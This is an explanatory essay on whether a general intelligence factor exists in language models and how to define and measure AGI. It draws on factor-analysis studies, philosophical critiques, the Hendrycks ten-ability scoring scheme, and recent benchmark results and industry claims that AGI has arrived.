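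Even if g has a single cause, it describes how the members of a group differ from one another, not their breadth, or the range of things they can do. Researchers have found evidence of g in mice and dogs, though a mouse can't do as many things as a person. If a species could do only four things, and any member good at one was good at all four, it would have a very strong g and hardly any breadth.

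### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar factor in language models. They took the published scores of 591 models on 12 tests in subjects such as arithmetic, history, law and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

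The tests may explain part of this gap. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable and the correlations higher. The tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had already learned.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports just one, which accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten popular tests. It attributes this partly to a flaw in the tests, many of which measure the same thing.

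A simpler reason for the correlations is that newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* therefore corrects for each model's release date. Among 19 models scored on the same five tests, the general factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores before the correction and 77% after. Progress over time explains some of the pattern, but models released at about the same time also tend to do well or badly across the tests.

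The paper also argues that models are specialising in ways the general factor doesn't capture. After removing the factor, it finds that models strong on some tests are weak on others, with an average correlation of −0.24. But removing the factor is almost the same as comparing each model's scores with its own average, and no model can be above its own average on every test. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Better evidence of specialisation is that scores on the two hardest reasoning tests still rose and fell together after the factor was removed.

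None of these studies can show what the models have in common. They may share a way of reasoning, or they may all do well because their developers used more computing power and much the same text. The studies also cannot show whether any model is general, because the factor only describes how models differ from one another.

A strong common factor makes it reasonable to rank models by a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model came first of 74 on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, compared with a median of 40 for similar models. But a model can rank first and still not be good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects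 of employees.

### Circular or mystical?

Pinker accepts the statistical g but thinks the term "general intelligence" is meaningless in debates about AI. In a letter from the time of GPT-3, he complained that most descriptions of AGI were either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. The mystical descriptions are of a power to solve any problem, which no physical system could have.

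Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, a clever basketball tactic is stupid if the player is trying to lose or the rules are different. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "just better and better gadgets". He asks who would care whether the best self-driving car was also a good babysitter.

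He is right about many of the definitions, but there are others. If intelligence means attaining goals in environments, then a mind that can attain more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments is more general, and that definition is neither circular nor mystical. His prediction has also held up badly. He noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write a legal brief, except to show how convincing its imitations were. People now use a single language model to do both, and to write software. Developers found that training one broad system was often a good way to get many useful gadgets.

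### Strange intelligence

A mind can be more or less general even if no single scale measures generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists. To give a mind one score, we would have to list every kind of goal and environment and decide how much each one counts. They say any such list would be arbitrary, and another equally plausible list would give a very different result.

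For example, suppose one system scores 90 on exams and 40 on practical projects, while another scores 60 on both. If exams and projects count equally, the first system wins, 65 to 60. If projects count double, it loses, about 57 to 60. But if one system did better on both, it would win however we weighted them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can therefore still make some comparisons, and they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

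On one view, human intelligence is "familiar" and that of AI systems is "strange". A strange intelligence may do some things far better than any person and then make a mistake that no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. On this view, such mistakes are like optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to impressive results. In people, a high score on an IQ test goes with being good at many other things, so we can learn a lot about a person from a short test. We can't assume that these connections hold in a machine. A chatbot with an above-average IQ score might still be unable to run a shop, and we would have to test it on shopkeeping to find out.

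Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest measuring generality directly instead of treating intelligence as a hidden quality. One of their measures compares a system's success with the difficulty of the tasks. The most general system would succeed at everything up to some level of difficulty and then fail, while a more specialised one would do some hard tasks and miss some easy ones. On this measure, a model that solves research problems in mathematics but fails at simple everyday reasoning is less general than its best results suggest. Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide which are easy. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires, but these depend on who or what is doing it. Walking across a room takes little effort for a person but a great deal of engineering for a robot.

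### A collection of narrow experts

General intelligence may be nothing more than a large number of narrow skills, in people as well as machines. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) defends this view against David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. Their example is the inverse-square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. They said a vast collection of separate calculators would not be intelligent, however many problems it could solve.

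Kilov replies that most people would fail this test. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody mentioned that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 solved the problem. In another experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, and 76% found at least part of the solution.

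Experts are often narrow too. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture, although they search images for a living. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov thinks experts look flexible mainly because they have met so many variations that few cases are new to them. He concludes that general intelligence in a machine could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised parts and no common principle. He says that if we count narrow human expertise as intelligence, we have to count this too.

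The view that intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities fits surprisingly well with g, because Thomson showed that many separate processes can produce the correlations Spearman found. It is also a good reply to the claim that a machine has to work by elegant general principles. But it explains breadth better than it explains learning. A radiologist had to learn to read X-rays, and could take up bridge next year. To handle unfamiliar tasks, the collection also needs a way to add new abilities.

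### Scoring machines on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, accept that intelligence has many parts but still give each machine a total. To measure how close a machine comes to a well-educated adult, their standard for AGI, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. It places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrower skills below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100:

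| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, the ability people use when they learn a job over several months. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving speed as much weight as memory, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a mind to an engine held back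 by its weakest parts, give a similar warning and recommend reporting all ten scores.

If we took the engine analogy seriously, we might multiply the ten scores instead of adding them. GPT-5 would then score zero because of its memory. But Henry Molaison, who couldn't form new conscious memories after brain surgery, would also score close to zero, even though he could hold a conversation and had an above-average IQ. A zero seems as misleading for him as an average that doesn't reflect his amnesia.

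The total also depends on which senses the test includes. A deaf mathematician could lose up to 10 points on hearing, but few people would call her less intelligent for it.

LeCun and his colleagues' complaint that people are general only by definition also applies to this test. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and build their test from human abilities, so the test can't show whether humans are general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* calls the definition inconsistent for this reason, and also unnecessarily narrow. A machine gains no points for exceeding the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that settled a famous open problem would score no higher in that subject.

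The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem with drawings shared online. The usual drawing shows human ability as a circle that AI gradually fills. The data scientist Colin Fraser instead drew AI as a spiky star and human ability as another, since we are good at reading faces and bad at probability. Human ability might also look very jagged in a drawing centered on a bat's abilities, such as echolocation.

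The test can still measure how close a machine is to an educated adult, which is useful to know if the machine may do an educated adult's job. But the standard is higher than "educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in all ten areas, and that having a degree isn't enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, and it would help to know by how much.

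A human test also may not measure the same ability in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because we can hold only a few in mind, whereas a language model has the whole list in front of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, but somebody had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests for machines.

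### Expert exams and freelance work

Current models are still uneven, though at a much higher level than GPT-5. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In early 2025 the best model scored only 8%, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

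The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as what a professional had delivered. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, GPT-6 Astra on about 21%, and the best agent of October 2025 on 2.5%.

One test may be harder than the other, so scores of 74 and 41 don't by themselves show that a model is uneven. We need to compare them with what people can do. Nobody knows enough about hummingbirds, ancient languages and abstract algebra to get close to 74% unaided. But a competent animator can usually finish an animation to a professional standard, while Fable 5.2 fails on most projects. So the model scores higher than any individual could on the test of knowledge, but is less reliable than a specialist at the specialist's own work.

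The human standard on this index comes from many specialists, each working in their own field. If the animator had to do all the projects, they would probably fail at architecture and most of the other fields, and might well complete fewer than 41% of the projects. Fable 5.2 may therefore already be broader than any single person on both tests, though a client with one project would still usually do better to hire the specialist. The animator could also spend a few years training as an architect, but neither test measures this ability to learn a new field.

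### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had said so before. Both men's companies benefit when people believe AGI has arrived, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

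It is hard to check, because neither man said what he meant by AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from a research society that holds a yearly conference on the subject, notes that they gave no definition, test or threshold. The answer depends heavily on which one we choose:

| What AGI has to do | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|
| Take on an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, several years ago |
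| Do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues in February 2026, though others disagree |
| Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Not in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No, judging by the freelance projects |
| Make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not shown for Astra, which would need a robot |

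The fourth definition is from OpenAI's charter, which also requires the system to be highly autonomous. Astra matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects, and much valuable work, such as nursing and plumbing, can't be done on a computer. So Brockman would have been wrong if he had been using his company's published definition. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject definitions of this sort because narrow products, such as the iPhone, can also make a great deal of money.

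The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of published tests and found that researchers have no generally accepted test of general intelligence. Astra's scores were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office work. The society had no direct evidence about Astra for some of the proposed tests. It also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced the same month, because a different and more capable model found it. Crediting one system with the achievements of several makes it look more general than it is, and the same is true of people.

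One test on the list is from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Marcus referred to it in his reply to Huang. They set ten very different tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning a new video game within a few hours, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. But probably no one alive could pass, so failing can't show that a machine is less general than a person.
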